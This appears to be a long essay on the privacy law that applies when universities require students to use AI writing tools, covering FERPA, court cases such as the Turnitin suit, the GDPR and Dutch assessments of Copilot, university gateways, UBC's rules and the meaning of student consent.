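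A chat on ChatGPT Edu seems closer to an entry in a secure database than to a quiz on a classmate's desk, because OpenAI stores it under a contract with the university, which chooses how long to keep it and can download it. On the other hand, the student can delete the chat at any time, and it would be odd if she could demand a hearing to correct a chatbot's reply. I think the text of FERPA favors counting the chat as an education record, because it covers records that a contractor keeps for the university, but *Owasso* does not settle the question. A university would be wise to treat these chats as education records.

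The usage report on Dana Reyes is an easier case, since it names her and the university compiles and keeps it. Even so, *A Comprehensive Review of the U.S. Department of Education FERPA Guidance* (2026), by the registrars' association AACRAO, lists metadata and AI-generated analytics among the hard cases.

If a student hands in an AI conversation along with her essay, the instructor also has a copy. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *FERPA and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives staff a rule for a similar problem, AI summaries of meetings with students. A summary that only the host sees, as a memory aid, is a private note, but it becomes an education record once the host shares it or uploads it to a shared drive. By the same rule, notes on a student's chat that an instructor doesn't share would also be private notes. The chat itself would not, because the student wrote it and the instructor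 is keeping it as coursework.

### When a company counts as a school official

The exception that matters most for AI tools is the one for "school officials" with a legitimate educational interest in the records. In 2008 the Department extended it to contractors, as the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) records. Under §99.31(a)(1), a company qualifies if it meets three conditions:

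- It performs a service for which the university would otherwise use employees.
- It is under the university's direct control in how it uses and maintains education records.
- It follows §99.33(a), which bars it from passing the information on without consent and from using it for any purpose other than the one for which it received it.

A chatbot that comments on drafts does some of the work of a writing tutor, so the first condition is probably easy to meet. The other two depend on the contract. For research studies, §99.31(a)(6) requires a written agreement that covers the purpose, scope and duration of the study and the destruction of the data. The school official exception doesn't list required terms, but a university without a contract would struggle to show direct control. At a minimum, the contract should define the service, limit the company to that service, let the university decide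 how the company stores and deletes records, and forbid the company to pass them on.

Clarke (2026), in *Logged In, Left Behind*, objects that a school can in practice make a commercial AI platform a "school official" with one contract clause and then exercise little oversight. That may well happen, but the clause alone does not satisfy the regulation, which requires the university to have direct control over the company's use of student records. A company that decides for itself how to use the records does not meet that requirement.

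Training AI models on student records is the clearest test of what the law allows without consent. If a university discloses records so that students can get help with writing, training a general model for other customers hardly seems to serve the same purpose. Venzke (2025) argued in *Statement of Cody Venzke*, testimony to Congress for the American Civil Liberties Union, that FERPA's limits on purpose and control apply to educational AI as they do to other classroom software. A university that opted in to training on its ChatGPT Edu chats would have a much weaker legal position.

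When the school official exception applies, FERPA gives the student no right to refuse. She may not learn which companies have her records. The university's annual notice must explain who counts as a school official but doesn't have to name them, and §99.32(d) exempts disclosures to school officials from the log the university keeps in her file.

The exception also restricts the university's own staff. The university must use reasonable methods to ensure that officials see only the records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. An administrator who can open every chat in the workspace therefore may not browse them out of curiosity, and an instructor would need such an interest to read a student's chats from another course.

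### Directory information and de-identified data

A university may also disclose "directory information" without consent if it has told students what this includes and given them time to opt out. The category covers details that would not generally be harmful to disclose, such as a student's name, email address, major and enrolment status. A university could use this exception to give a company the details needed to open a student's account, but not to disclose the student's essays, prompts or the number of messages the student sent.

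Under §99.37(c), opting out does not stop the university from disclosing a student's name, identifier or university email address in a class she is taking, or from requiring her to disclose them. A university might argue that this lets it register her for a class chatbot. But the wording fits a class list or an online discussion better than disclosure to an outside company, so a university would do better to rely on the school official exception.

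Under §99.31(b), a university, or a company that has received its records, may release them without consent after de-identifying them, which means removing all personally identifiable information. FERPA then no longer limits the purposes the data can be used for, although a contract still can. Some people have proposed requiring students to opt in first.

The regulation requires more than removing a list of identifiers, which is how Clarke describes the standard. Whoever releases the data must reasonably determine that nobody could identify the student from it, taking into account repeated releases and other available information. Indirect clues count as identifying if a reasonable person in the school community, without personal knowledge of the circumstances, could use them to identify the student with reasonable certainty.

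This test might not protect the essay about the bakery fire. The people in the student's home town who would recognise it are not part of the school community, and a classmate might never have heard of the fire. But if a local newspaper had named the family, a classmate could quickly find the name. A careful university would not release the essay, but the university or company makes that judgement itself, and the student would probably never hear about it.

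### The consumer-account gap

FERPA arguably does not apply when an instructor tells the class to open free ChatGPT accounts. The law restricts what a university discloses from the records it maintains. Here, the student types the essay into ChatGPT herself, under her own agreement with OpenAI, and the university keeps no copy, so it has arguably disclosed nothing. If so, the student has the least FERPA protection when she uses the type of account that allows training and ads by default.

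OpenAI takes no instructions from the university and may not know that the assignment exists, which weakens the argument that it acts for the university because the instructor chose its tool and made it compulsory. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* explains that outside providers can be school officials because they act for the institution, not because they sell it something. *Owasso* also makes it difficult to argue that the student is the university's agent when she follows the instructor's directions.

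A better reply relies on the definition of disclosure, which includes permitting access to information "by any means". An instructor who orders students to give their drafts to a company has arguably permitted access. But the information must come from an education record, and a draft on a student's laptop is not one. Even if the student has already handed in the same draft, FERPA doesn't restrict what she does with her own copy.

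So the argument is mostly right, at least for text students enter themselves. FERPA would still apply if the instructor uploaded a class list or pasted in a student's essay. If students handed in their chats, FERPA would probably protect the university's copy but not OpenAI's. And if the university later claimed a student's account and moved it into its workspace, the chats could become education records from then on.

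Wisconsin–Madison forbids staff to share FERPA-protected data with an AI tool that has not undergone appropriate review. An instructor there who pasted a student's essay into an unreviewed chatbot would break this rule and probably FERPA, but FERPA would probably not apply if the instructor told the student to paste it in. A university that pays for a contract also takes on legal duties it could avoid by sending students to the free version. Universities can close this gap in the law themselves by forbidding instructors to require consumer accounts.

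### What happens when a university breaks the rules

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that a student cannot sue a university for violating FERPA. An employee of Gonzaga, a private university in Washington State, overheard a student say that John Doe, who was training to be a teacher, had committed sexual misconduct. The employee investigated and named him to the state agency that certified teachers. He learned of this only when the university refused him the character affidavit he needed to teach. A jury awarded him $1,155,000, including $450,000 for the FERPA violation.

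The Court held that he could not sue for the FERPA violation. In FERPA, Congress had told the Secretary of Education not to fund universities with a "policy or practice" of releasing records, but it had not given individual students a right they could enforce in court. The decision concerned only the FERPA claim, and the other $705,000 was for claims under Washington State tort and contract law. A student whose university broke a specific promise about her chats might still have a claim under state law.

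Otherwise she can complain to the Department within 180 days of when she knew, or should have known, of the violation. Her complaint must allege specific facts. If the Department finds a violation, it tells the university what to change and gives it time to comply voluntarily. The Department can withhold funds or end the university's eligibility for them only if the university refuses. If a company improperly passes records on, the university that supplied them must deny the company access to its student records for at least five years. Such a ban could seriously disrupt the university's courses, though losing one university would matter little to a large AI company.

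According to Clarke, as of 2025 the Department had never imposed a financial penalty under FERPA. A complaint would also come too late for a student whose essay is due within days. It could still help later students, since the Department can require the university to change its practice.

The Department's recent guidance has mostly covered other subjects. *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (Cole and Donley, 2026) describes March 2025 guidance on school policies that keep a student's gender identity from parents, and several investigations that followed. *Trump Admin. Turns to Student Privacy Laws in Gender Identity Fights* (Walsh, 2026) reported in September that federal officials were citing student privacy laws increasingly often in such disputes. These cases have little bearing on universities, where the rights under FERPA belong to the student.

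In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Education wrote to university presidents about a national study of student voting that used data from more than 1,000 institutions (*SPPO DCL to IHEs Regarding NSLVE*, 2026). The letter shows that the Department is willing to question what data universities give to outside organisations. A month earlier, Langevine (2026) had urged it to issue binding guidance on AI and student data in higher education, in *Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance*. Until the Department does, universities have to apply rules from 2008 and 2011 to chatbots.

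### State law and the Federal Trade Commission

Venzke points out that FERPA does not override stronger state privacy laws. However, the best-known student privacy laws protect schoolchildren and do little for university students. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act bars education technology companies from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising, and at least 13 states have laws modelled on it.

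An adult student can use general consumer privacy laws instead. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask large companies to give them a copy of their data, delete it, or stop selling it. Virginia's equivalent exempts universities and any data that FERPA regulates. These laws are therefore most useful for consumer accounts, where FERPA protects students least. They give a student some control over her data after she signs up, but no right to refuse an assignment.

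The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which protects adults as well as children. The FTC could act against a company that trained on students' chats after promising not to. In 2023 it took action against Edmodo, a classroom platform, for collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. Clarke notes that the resulting order made Edmodo delete models and algorithms it had trained on the data. University students could not rely on the children's privacy law applied in that case, but having to delete a model would be a far more serious penalty for an AI company than losing a contract.

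In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on privacy policies, safeguards and safety incidents. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The inquiry is not specifically about students, and a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. The inquiry may eventually show whether the companies kept their promises to consumers, but an instructor planning a spring course can't wait for the result.

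### The pupils who sued Turnitin

The closest precedent for required use comes from high schools. Turnitin, then owned by iParadigms, checks essays for plagiarism by comparing them with websites, publications and earlier student papers. Schools can also choose to have Turnitin keep each new essay for future comparisons. Two high schools, one in Virginia and one in Arizona, chose this option and gave a zero to any student who refused to submit work through the service.

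Four pupils sued iParadigms, the company that owned Turnitin, for copyright infringement. To use Turnitin, each had to click "I Agree" to terms that they could not change and that excluded the company's liability for damages. They agreed, but wrote on their essays that they did not consent to archiving. Turnitin archived the essays anyway. The pupils' lawyer had registered the copyright in each essay shortly before it was submitted, so the lawsuit was evidently planned.

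#### What the trial court said about clicking "I agree"

In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2008), Judge Claude Hilton ruled for the company on both contract and copyright grounds. He held that clicking "I Agree" created a binding contract, and that a note on an essay could not change it. The pupils argued that they could cancel the contract because they were minors. Hilton answered that they had accepted its benefits, including their grades and the standing to bring the lawsuit.

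The pupils also argued that they had agreed under duress. Hilton found no evidence that iParadigms had coerced them, and no support for cancelling a contract because a third party, such as a school, had applied the pressure. He also considered the pressure lawful, since schools may decide how to deal with plagiarism and hire a company to help. In his view, pupils who objected to the requirement should take it up with their schools. Goldman, in *Clickthrough Agreement Binding Against Minors*, called the consent illusory because many students would fail their courses if they refused. A court can enforce such an agreement without settling whether the consent was morally valid.

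The pupils did win one point on contract. iParadigms wanted them to pay its legal costs under a separate usage policy, which Turnitin linked to on every page. Hilton refused because they had never clicked to accept the policy and there was no evidence they had read it.

#### What the appeal court decided about copyright

In 2009 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the result on copyright alone. Judge Traxler (2009), in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, held that archiving the essays was fair use, which the law permits without the author's consent. The court weighed four factors:

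- **Purpose:** Turnitin made money from the essays, but used them to detect plagiarism, which had nothing to do with what they expressed.
- **Nature of the work:** The essays were creative and unpublished, but Turnitin did not publish them, and none of its employees read them.
- **Amount:** Turnitin copied whole essays, but it needed them for comparison.
- **Market:** The archive did not compete with the essays. It might make them harder to sell to cheats, but the pupils had testified that they would not sell them for that purpose.

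The court then declined to rule on whether the "I Agree" terms were an enforceable contract. Proskauer's *Are Clickwrap Agreements with Minors Enforceable?* (2009) explains that this left Hilton's ruling on that point intact. It remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow but don't have to.

#### How far the case applies to chatbots

A university student would probably have a weaker contract argument than the pupils did. Most university students are adults, so they can't argue that they were too young to agree. A company could also repeat the argument that any pressure came from the university. The student's best argument might be the one about the usage policy, if the chatbot's sign-up page did not require her to accept the disputed term.

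The copyright ruling is less helpful to AI companies. Turnitin stored essays to compare them with other essays, but a company that trains a model on a student's draft uses the draft's wording to help the model write. The company could not easily claim that this use was unrelated to expression, and its contractors may also read the draft. It could still argue that training serves a new purpose and does not harm the market for first-year essays. If the student had accepted terms that allowed training, the company might not need to rely on fair use.

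Neither court ruled on FERPA, so the case does not establish that a school's disclosures to Turnitin were lawful. It does suggest that a student who objects to being required to use Turnitin has little to gain from suing the company and should start with the instructor or the university.

### A decision table for instructors

| Plan | Does FERPA apply? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Students use a tool under the university's contract | Probably, but the university does not need consent if the company qualifies as a school official | Ask whether the contract covers this tool, gives the university control and bars other uses |
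| The instructor puts students' work into a tool the university has not approved | Yes, in most cases | Don't do it without each student's signed consent to that disclosure |
| Students must open consumer accounts | Probably not, for text they enter themselves | Use an institutional account or offer another way to do the work |
| Students hand in their chats | Probably, for the copy the university keeps | Store them in a university system and limit who can see them |
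| The instructor wants to share chats without names | Yes, unless nobody could reasonably identify the students | Get written consent for anything personal |

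## Assessing a tool under European and Canadian privacy law

Under FERPA, a university needs a student's consent unless an exception applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, instead requires a university to have one of six legal bases for anything it does with personal data. Consent is one of the six, but a weak one when the tool is required. The GDPR also covers any information about an identifiable person, so a European university doesn't need to decide whether a chat is an education record.

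### Why consent rarely supports a requirement

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of agreement. Under Article 7, a student can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as she gave it, and the university must be able to prove she consented. Recital 43, part of the explanatory text before the articles, rules out consent where a clear imbalance of power makes free agreement unlikely, and gives public authorities as its main example. This is relevant to students because most European universities are public and the instructor who asks for consent also grades their work.

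The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives a school example in its Guidelines 05/2020 on consent. A public school asks students whether it may print their photographs in a student magazine. The Board accepts their consent as long as they can refuse without being denied education or services or suffering any other harm.

A student can refuse to appear in a magazine and still finish her course, but she can't skip a graded assignment. Her consent to using a chatbot isn't free if she would lose marks by refusing, and if she can refuse without penalty, the university isn't really requiring the chatbot. Consent can therefore be a legal basis for optional use, but hardly ever for required use, whatever moral weight one gives to an agreement made under pressure.

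### A task in the public interest

Public universities usually rely instead on Article 6(1)(e), which allows processing necessary for a task in the public interest. Teaching is such a task where national law assigns it to the university. Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. In its general guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, gives the example of a university that might rely on its public task for teaching and research, and on consent or other grounds for raising money from alumni.

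The university then has to show that the processing is necessary. Under Recital 39, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Read strictly, this would rule out most required use of AI writing tools, since classmates and tutors can also comment on drafts. But the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "necessary" more broadly. In *Huber* (2008), it accepted that Germany's central register of foreign nationals could be necessary if it helped authorities apply residence law more effectively. By that reasoning, a university could defend using a chatbot that gives thirty students comments within a minute, even though a tutor could do the same work in a week.

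That defence supports using the tool more strongly than it supports requiring students to open consumer accounts. If the university can offer the same comments through a system that sends the company less data, it will struggle to show that the accounts are necessary.

Essays that contain data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or a few other subjects need a second justification, because Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of such data. Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, points out that a university using ChatGPT must meet one of the exceptions in Article 9(2) before it processes this data. The best-known exception is explicit consent, which again raises the question of whether students can consent freely to a tool their university requires. An essay about a mother's illness also contains the mother's health data, and she has not been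 asked for consent.

The choice of legal basis affects how a student can get out.

| | Consent | Task in the public interest |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | She has to agree | The university has to inform her, but needs no agreement |
| How she stops it | She withdraws consent | She objects under Article 21 |
| Reasons | None needed | Reasons arising from her own situation |
| Can the university refuse? | No | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests |
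| While she waits | The university must stop | She can ask it to restrict use of her data until it decides |
| Data already processed | Earlier use stays lawful, but she can usually ask for deletion | She can ask for deletion if her objection succeeds |

The right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR may help a student more than the right to withdraw consent, even though withdrawal is the stronger option on paper. A student who withdraws consent to a compulsory tool still has an assignment to hand in, whereas the university has to answer an objection with reasons. A student whose essay describes her father's trial has a good objection, but one who wants to learn to start from a blank page has a weaker one, since her complaint has little to do with her data. Both may find the procedure slow, because the university normally has a month to reply and the essay may be due within days.

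#### When the class opens consumer accounts

An instructor who sends students to the free version of ChatGPT may put their chats outside FERPA, the American student privacy law. It is harder to put them outside European privacy law. Global Campus of Human Rights advises universities to first determine whether they are a controller (the party that decides why and how to process the data), a processor that follows someone else's instructions, or a joint controller with the company.

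The Court of Justice decided a comparable case in 2018. Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, ran a Facebook page and argued that Facebook alone was responsible for the visitor data it collected. The Court held the two jointly responsible because the company had given Facebook the opportunity to collect the data by setting up the page. An instructor who orders a class to open ChatGPT accounts gives OpenAI a similar opportunity, and the students have less choice than the page's visitors did. A university could still answer that it only sets the assignment and has no influence over what OpenAI does with the chats.

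### How SURF assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, its version of a privacy impact assessment, where processing is likely to create a high risk to people. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) offers public bodies a template for Copilot, broadly based on a sample from the Irish regulator. The template saves work, but Microsoft has an interest in the outcome of the assessment, so a university can take the technical facts from the company but should make the judgements itself.

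The best public example comes from the Netherlands. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, examined Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. It worked with SLM, the Justice Ministry team that negotiates with Microsoft for the Dutch government. SURF's assessment covers the paid education version, which only adults may use.

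An assessor first writes down a purpose narrow enough to test. "Using AI in teaching" is too broad, but "giving each student comments on one draft of a personal essay" is specific enough. SURF assessed the product in general and left institutions to assess their own uses. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* similarly advises British health organisations that the risk depends on the use, so they may want a separate assessment for a particular use.

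The next test is necessity, or whether the purpose requires this tool and these data. A model can comment on an essay without the student's name, mailbox or other files, but the paid version of Copilot can access documents in SharePoint and OneDrive and messages in Exchange.

The third step is to trace where the data go. Privacy Company, the consultancy that did the work for SURF, intercepted Copilot's network traffic on Windows, macOS and in browsers. It found 208 types of telemetry event, the small automatic reports that software sends about its own use, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. The assessors also examined how Microsoft responded when someone asked for a copy of their data. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that the answers were incomplete and incomprehensible. Few universities could do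 this testing alone, which is a good reason to do it once for the whole country.

The assessor then rates each risk by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In December 2024, SURF found four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones in Copilot. The high risks concerned unclear data collection, incomplete answers to access requests, false or incomplete personal data in Copilot's replies, and long storage of usage data.

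Inaccuracy is a privacy risk because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. In one test, Copilot listed five recent scientific papers with different titles, but every reference led to the same article in a SharePoint folder of ten. An error about a person would be more serious. For example, if Copilot summarised an essay about a father's trial and added a conviction, it would produce a false statement about a real man.

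Some of the measures, such as explaining data collection, are up to Microsoft, but only a university can correct its own file permissions. SLM's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) stresses these permissions because they determine which files Copilot may use. If someone has accidentally shared a folder of notes about students with the whole university, Copilot can summarise it for anyone there. SLM also recommended training staff to spot wrong answers.

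The last step is to decide whether to use the tool. SLM concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, though small, controlled pilots could continue. SURF advised against using Copilot in education. If a university's assessment finds that a high risk remains after all the measures to reduce it, the university must consult the national regulator under Article 36 before using the tool.

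Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) reported that students and staff could use the assistant, Copilot, only if their institution gave permission. SURF advised institutions to withhold permission but could not require it, so the university had to decide whether to allow Copilot before anyone could use it in Word.

#### From red to amber

Computable reported that SURF would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks. Microsoft promised several improvements by April 2025, including a guide to understanding the responses to access requests and more detail about the data it collects to run the service.

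Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (September 2025) found no high risks, two medium risks and nine low risks. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's replies and the storage of usage data for 18 months. Microsoft replaces names in that data with codes, but someone might still trace the data to a person. A university can shorten the storage period by deleting the user's account, but this is little help to students who need their accounts for their degrees.

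SURF dropped its blanket advice against Copilot and told institutions to weigh each type of use. The nine low risks were low only if institutions took the recommended precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing search and writing a clear AI policy. SURF also asked them to pass on every complaint about inaccurate personal data.

The next reassessment, in May 2026, found the same two medium risks and gave the same advice, according to Kimmijser's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026). Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public-sector work in the Netherlands, stressed that responsible use was possible and defended the 18 months as a maximum for data that keeps the service secure and working. He also called Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands to have undergone a full assessment. Whether that is true depends on whether "full" excludes Privacy Company's *New DPIA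 on EduGenAI* (2025), which had assessed SURF's own alternative eight months earlier, while the service was still in development and the assessors could not yet test its accuracy.

Dutch universities have drawn different conclusions about Copilot. The University of Twente planned to give it to 250 staff from late September 2026. Its security chief, Henk Swaters, thought it better to provide AI safely than to hold it back, since many people were already using it (Kuipers, 2026, *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*). Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences had offered the Copilot included in its Microsoft 365 package, but restricted it because the terms and features had changed and the university could no longer vouch for safe use (van Gameren, 2026, *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*). Rotterdam's version may not be the paid one that SURF assessed, and students who see only the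 name "Copilot" will have trouble telling which assessment applies to them.

Rotterdam is waiting for EduGenAI, which SURF plans to bring into full operation from January 2027. SURF (2026) has announced that its members, from vocational colleges to research universities, will get access that month to its AI infrastructure for teaching and research.

SURF's assessment helps a university decide whether to offer Copilot at all, but none of this makes Copilot suitable for required use. A university that wants to require a first-year class to put personal essays through it still has to assess that use, and the reasons for caution are stronger when students can't refuse and the text is about their families.

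#### When an AI feature appears in old software

Default use needs an assessment too. A university may have assessed its word processor or course website years before the AI features arrived, and the GDPR requires it to review an assessment when the risk changes. In a draft assessment of its own use of Copilot, the British regulator, the ICO (2024), relied on its earlier review of Microsoft 365 for the ordinary services and examined what changed once it activated Copilot and Microsoft Graph, the system that connects Copilot to an organisation's files. A university could assess Gemini in Google Docs or IgniteAI in Canvas the same way, preferably before an administrator turns them on.

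New settings can also make a recent assessment out of date, so someone at the university has to read the release notes. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* describes "flex routing", which can send Copilot requests to be processed outside the EU. Organisations that leave it on may need a new impact assessment.

The EU AI Act adds few requirements for an ordinary writing chatbot. Its high-risk rules cover AI used to decide admissions, evaluate students' learning or monitor tests for cheating. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so universities should check which date now applies. *Rechtsgutachten zur Bedeutung der europäischen KI-Verordnung für Hochschulen* (2025), a German legal opinion, concludes that universities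 must also make sure that staff who are given AI tools for their work understand AI.

### German advice on compulsory registration

German universities have given instructors unusually direct advice about whether they may require students to register with ChatGPT. In a data protection presentation for teaching staff at the University of Potsdam, Marek Kneis says they may show outside tools in class but cannot require students to use them. Students who decline, or who use only the university's own service, GPT.UP, must not be disadvantaged. He reasons that Potsdam must ensure students' data are used only for the teaching purposes it has set, which it can't do with a commercial tool it doesn't control.

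*Rechtliche Fallen bei der Verwendung von KI Tools an der Hochschule* (2023), from RheinMain University of Applied Sciences, says that students who don't want to register with an American AI tool must be able to use it through a neutral account that the university provides. This prevents the company from getting the student's name and email address through registration. It doesn't help a student who objects to the tool itself, and if several students share an account, each may find the others' essays in its history.

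These are universities' instructions to their own staff, not court rulings, but they show how a cautious reading of the GDPR works in practice. Under the Potsdam rule, which is easy to follow, an instructor who wants to require a chatbot uses the university's.

### Gateways that hide the student's identity

A gateway is a website, run by the university, that passes messages between students and the AI company. The student logs in with her university account and types her prompt. The university's server sends the text to the company under the university's own credentials and passes back the reply. The company can see that the request came from the university, but it doesn't get the student's login, email address or IP address unless the university sends them.

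Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Hinweise zur Nutzung von GPT@RUB* (2024) describes a service that lets students and staff use OpenAI's models through their Bochum login. The university sends no personal traffic data to OpenAI's servers, but users must still read and follow OpenAI's terms of use. They also may not enter copyrighted material without the necessary rights, so they cannot paste in a classmate's essay without asking.

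Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, ran a more elaborate gateway for its ICT school in a six-month pilot with 300 users. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes how users chose a model from a menu that showed where each one ran and roughly what it cost. By default, the gateway sent requests to computers in the EU. GPT-4o ran in Sweden, Mistral's models in Germany and several open models in France. Anthropic's Claude was available only from the United States. Users who wanted a restricted version of Claude had to apply, state their intended use and acknowledge the privacy implications.

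That acknowledgement is closer to free consent than a compulsory sign-up is, because a student who dislikes American hosting can choose another model. An assignment that required Claude would remove that choice.

A gateway moves some of the privacy risk to the university. The Fontys system logs usage without recording the content of prompts, but its dashboards show each user's spending and activity. Those figures resemble the message counts in Dana Reyes's record, and an instructor could misread them just as easily. The university needs rules on who may see them and how soon it deletes them. It should also tell students where their chat history is stored, since another part of the system could still keep a copy of what the log leaves out.

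Whoever runs the model still receives the essay itself. The Court of Justice ruled on a similar problem in September 2025. An EU body had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such comments might not count as personal data for the recipient if it has no reasonable means of identifying the writers, but that the body collecting them must tell people in advance who will receive them.

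So a gateway could turn a bland prompt into data that the company cannot link to anyone, but it would give much less protection to the essay about the bakery fire. The university would still have to tell its students which company gets their text, even if that company never learns who they are.

A gateway costs less than building a model. Twente has its own AI model but lacks the computing power to offer it to the whole university, and Huijts and Suilen judged that running open models on Fontys's own hardware would divert money and staff from teaching. A university that can afford a campus licence can probably afford to look into a gateway. Requiring students to use a gateway is also far easier to defend than requiring them to open a ChatGPT account.

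### The University of British Columbia's rule

Canada's best-known rule on required use works without the European apparatus of legal bases. The University of British Columbia (UBC) tells its instructors three things:

- They cannot require any tool that needs students' personal information unless the tool has passed the university's privacy impact assessment.
- If they strongly recommend an unapproved tool, they must provide an equivalent alternative for students who do not consent to giving it their personal information. Choosing the alternative must not put those students at risk of lower grades or a worse learning experience.
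- Tools that need no personal information at sign-up do not have to pass the assessment. Instructors who recommend them should warn students not to enter personal information, or anything they would want to publish or protect as intellectual property.

The rule fits the province's Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which governs public universities. The Act allows a university to collect personal information that is directly related to and necessary for one of its programmes, and it requires privacy impact assessments. Students can ask to see and correct their data, but the Act has no close equivalent of the European right to object. UBC's promise of an alternative therefore gives students an option they could not simply claim under the Act.

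UBC's *Privacy Impact Assessments for GenerativeAI Instructional Use* allowed instructors to require, "with caution", GPT-4o mini, which students could use in ChatGPT without signing in, but not GPT-4o, which needed an account. Later guidance on ChatGPT 5 kept the ban on requiring accounts. It did so because an account needs an email address and phone number, OpenAI stores the data outside Canada, and UBC has no agreement with the company governing how the data is used.

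Linking approval to particular models soon caused problems. UBC's Okanagan campus noted that OpenAI had changed the model behind the free version and stopped showing users which model they were using. The campus advised instructors to ask for the free or basic version and not to name a model.

One strength of UBC's rule is that an instructor can apply it in a minute by looking at the sign-up page. It also prevents the most obvious unfairness, requiring a student to become a company's customer to pass a course, and makes the instructor who wants the tool responsible for finding an alternative.

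#### What the sign-up page leaves out

The rule's weakness is that it covers what a tool asks for at sign-up, while the student's text may reveal much more. Suppose a UBC instructor sets the family essay and requires ChatGPT without an account. The student gives no name, email address or phone number, so the guidance permits the requirement. She then pastes in two pages about her father's bakery, the fire and the town where it happened. OpenAI still learns as much from the essay as it would if she had an account.

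The student is worse off in one way, because she has no account from which to delete the chat later. The approved route does more to keep her out of OpenAI's customer records than to protect what she wrote.

UBC warned in its guidance of a high risk of accidentally entering personal information or intellectual property, and it told instructors to teach safe use. For this assignment, though, a student writing about her family would enter personal information deliberately, so she can't both follow the warning and submit her essay. Even an essay about *Hamlet* is her intellectual property, and a student who took the warning literally could hardly submit any draft she might want to publish.

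Even after a tool passes a privacy assessment, an assignment can require students to use it in ways the approval doesn't cover. UBC approved Microsoft Copilot for Organizations, which students use with their university login, but told them not to enter personal information or intellectual property and to use it only for low-risk information.

The promise of an alternative applies only to tools that an instructor strongly recommends but that UBC has not approved. It does not help a student who objects to an approved tool, or one whose objection is that a chatbot would do her thinking for her.

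A better rule would keep UBC's test and also ask what students will have to type or upload to complete the assignment. An instructor teaching revision could give everyone the same invented essay to run through the chatbot, so that students learn how useful its comments are without submitting anything of their own. If the course needs comments on personal writing, the university should assess the tool for that use. Instructors can't foresee everything a student will type, but they know what they have asked the class to write about.

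## Deciding whether a student's agreement counts as consent

The law often lets a university use student data without asking the student, but she still has to click "I agree" to open an account, and an instructor can easily take that click as permission. A court might treat it as a binding contract, as one did when pupils sued Turnitin's owner. But the click is valid consent only if the student knows what she is agreeing to, agrees to each use of her data specifically, is free to refuse, and can change her mind later without penalty.

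Suppose the student with the family essay has to open a free ChatGPT account to pass her compulsory writing course.

### What a click leaves out

To give informed consent, a student needs to know which company gets her draft, who can read it, what else the company may do with it and how long the company keeps it. OpenAI publishes most of this, but it is spread across a privacy policy and many help pages, which she may not have time to read while writing an essay. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum doubts that clearer policies would help. Her paper *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) cited ample evidence that people don't read privacy policies and don't understand them when they do. She argued that asking for consent in this way wrongly assumes people can understand every fact relevant to their choice.

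Her pessimism applies more to the web as a whole than to a single assignment. An instructor knows the tool, the type of account and the task, and can put the important facts on half a page. Nobody can foresee every later use, but a good notice can give the student most of what they would otherwise have to search for in the company's documents.

Consent is specific if a student agrees to each use of her data separately. A single click on a sign-up page instead covers getting comments on a draft, storing it, training models on it and marketing to her. *Learning analytics and higher education* (Jones, 2019) gives the example of Piazza, a course question-and-answer service used by more than 750,000 students. Students gave Piazza information about their past classes, internships, majors and expected graduation dates. Piazza used this data to build a recruitment service and charged technology companies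 for access. A student who signed up to ask about a problem set probably did not expect recruiters to search for her. A notice could have warned her of this use, but she would have needed a separate setting to refuse it and still use Piazza for her course.

Whether the student's agreement is voluntary depends on what would happen if she refused. In this case she would fail the assignment, and she can't drop the course because her degree requires it. She could in theory transfer to another university, but Rubel and Jones (2016) argue in *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics* that being able to go elsewhere doesn't make agreement voluntary, because choosing among unattractive options is not an autonomous choice.

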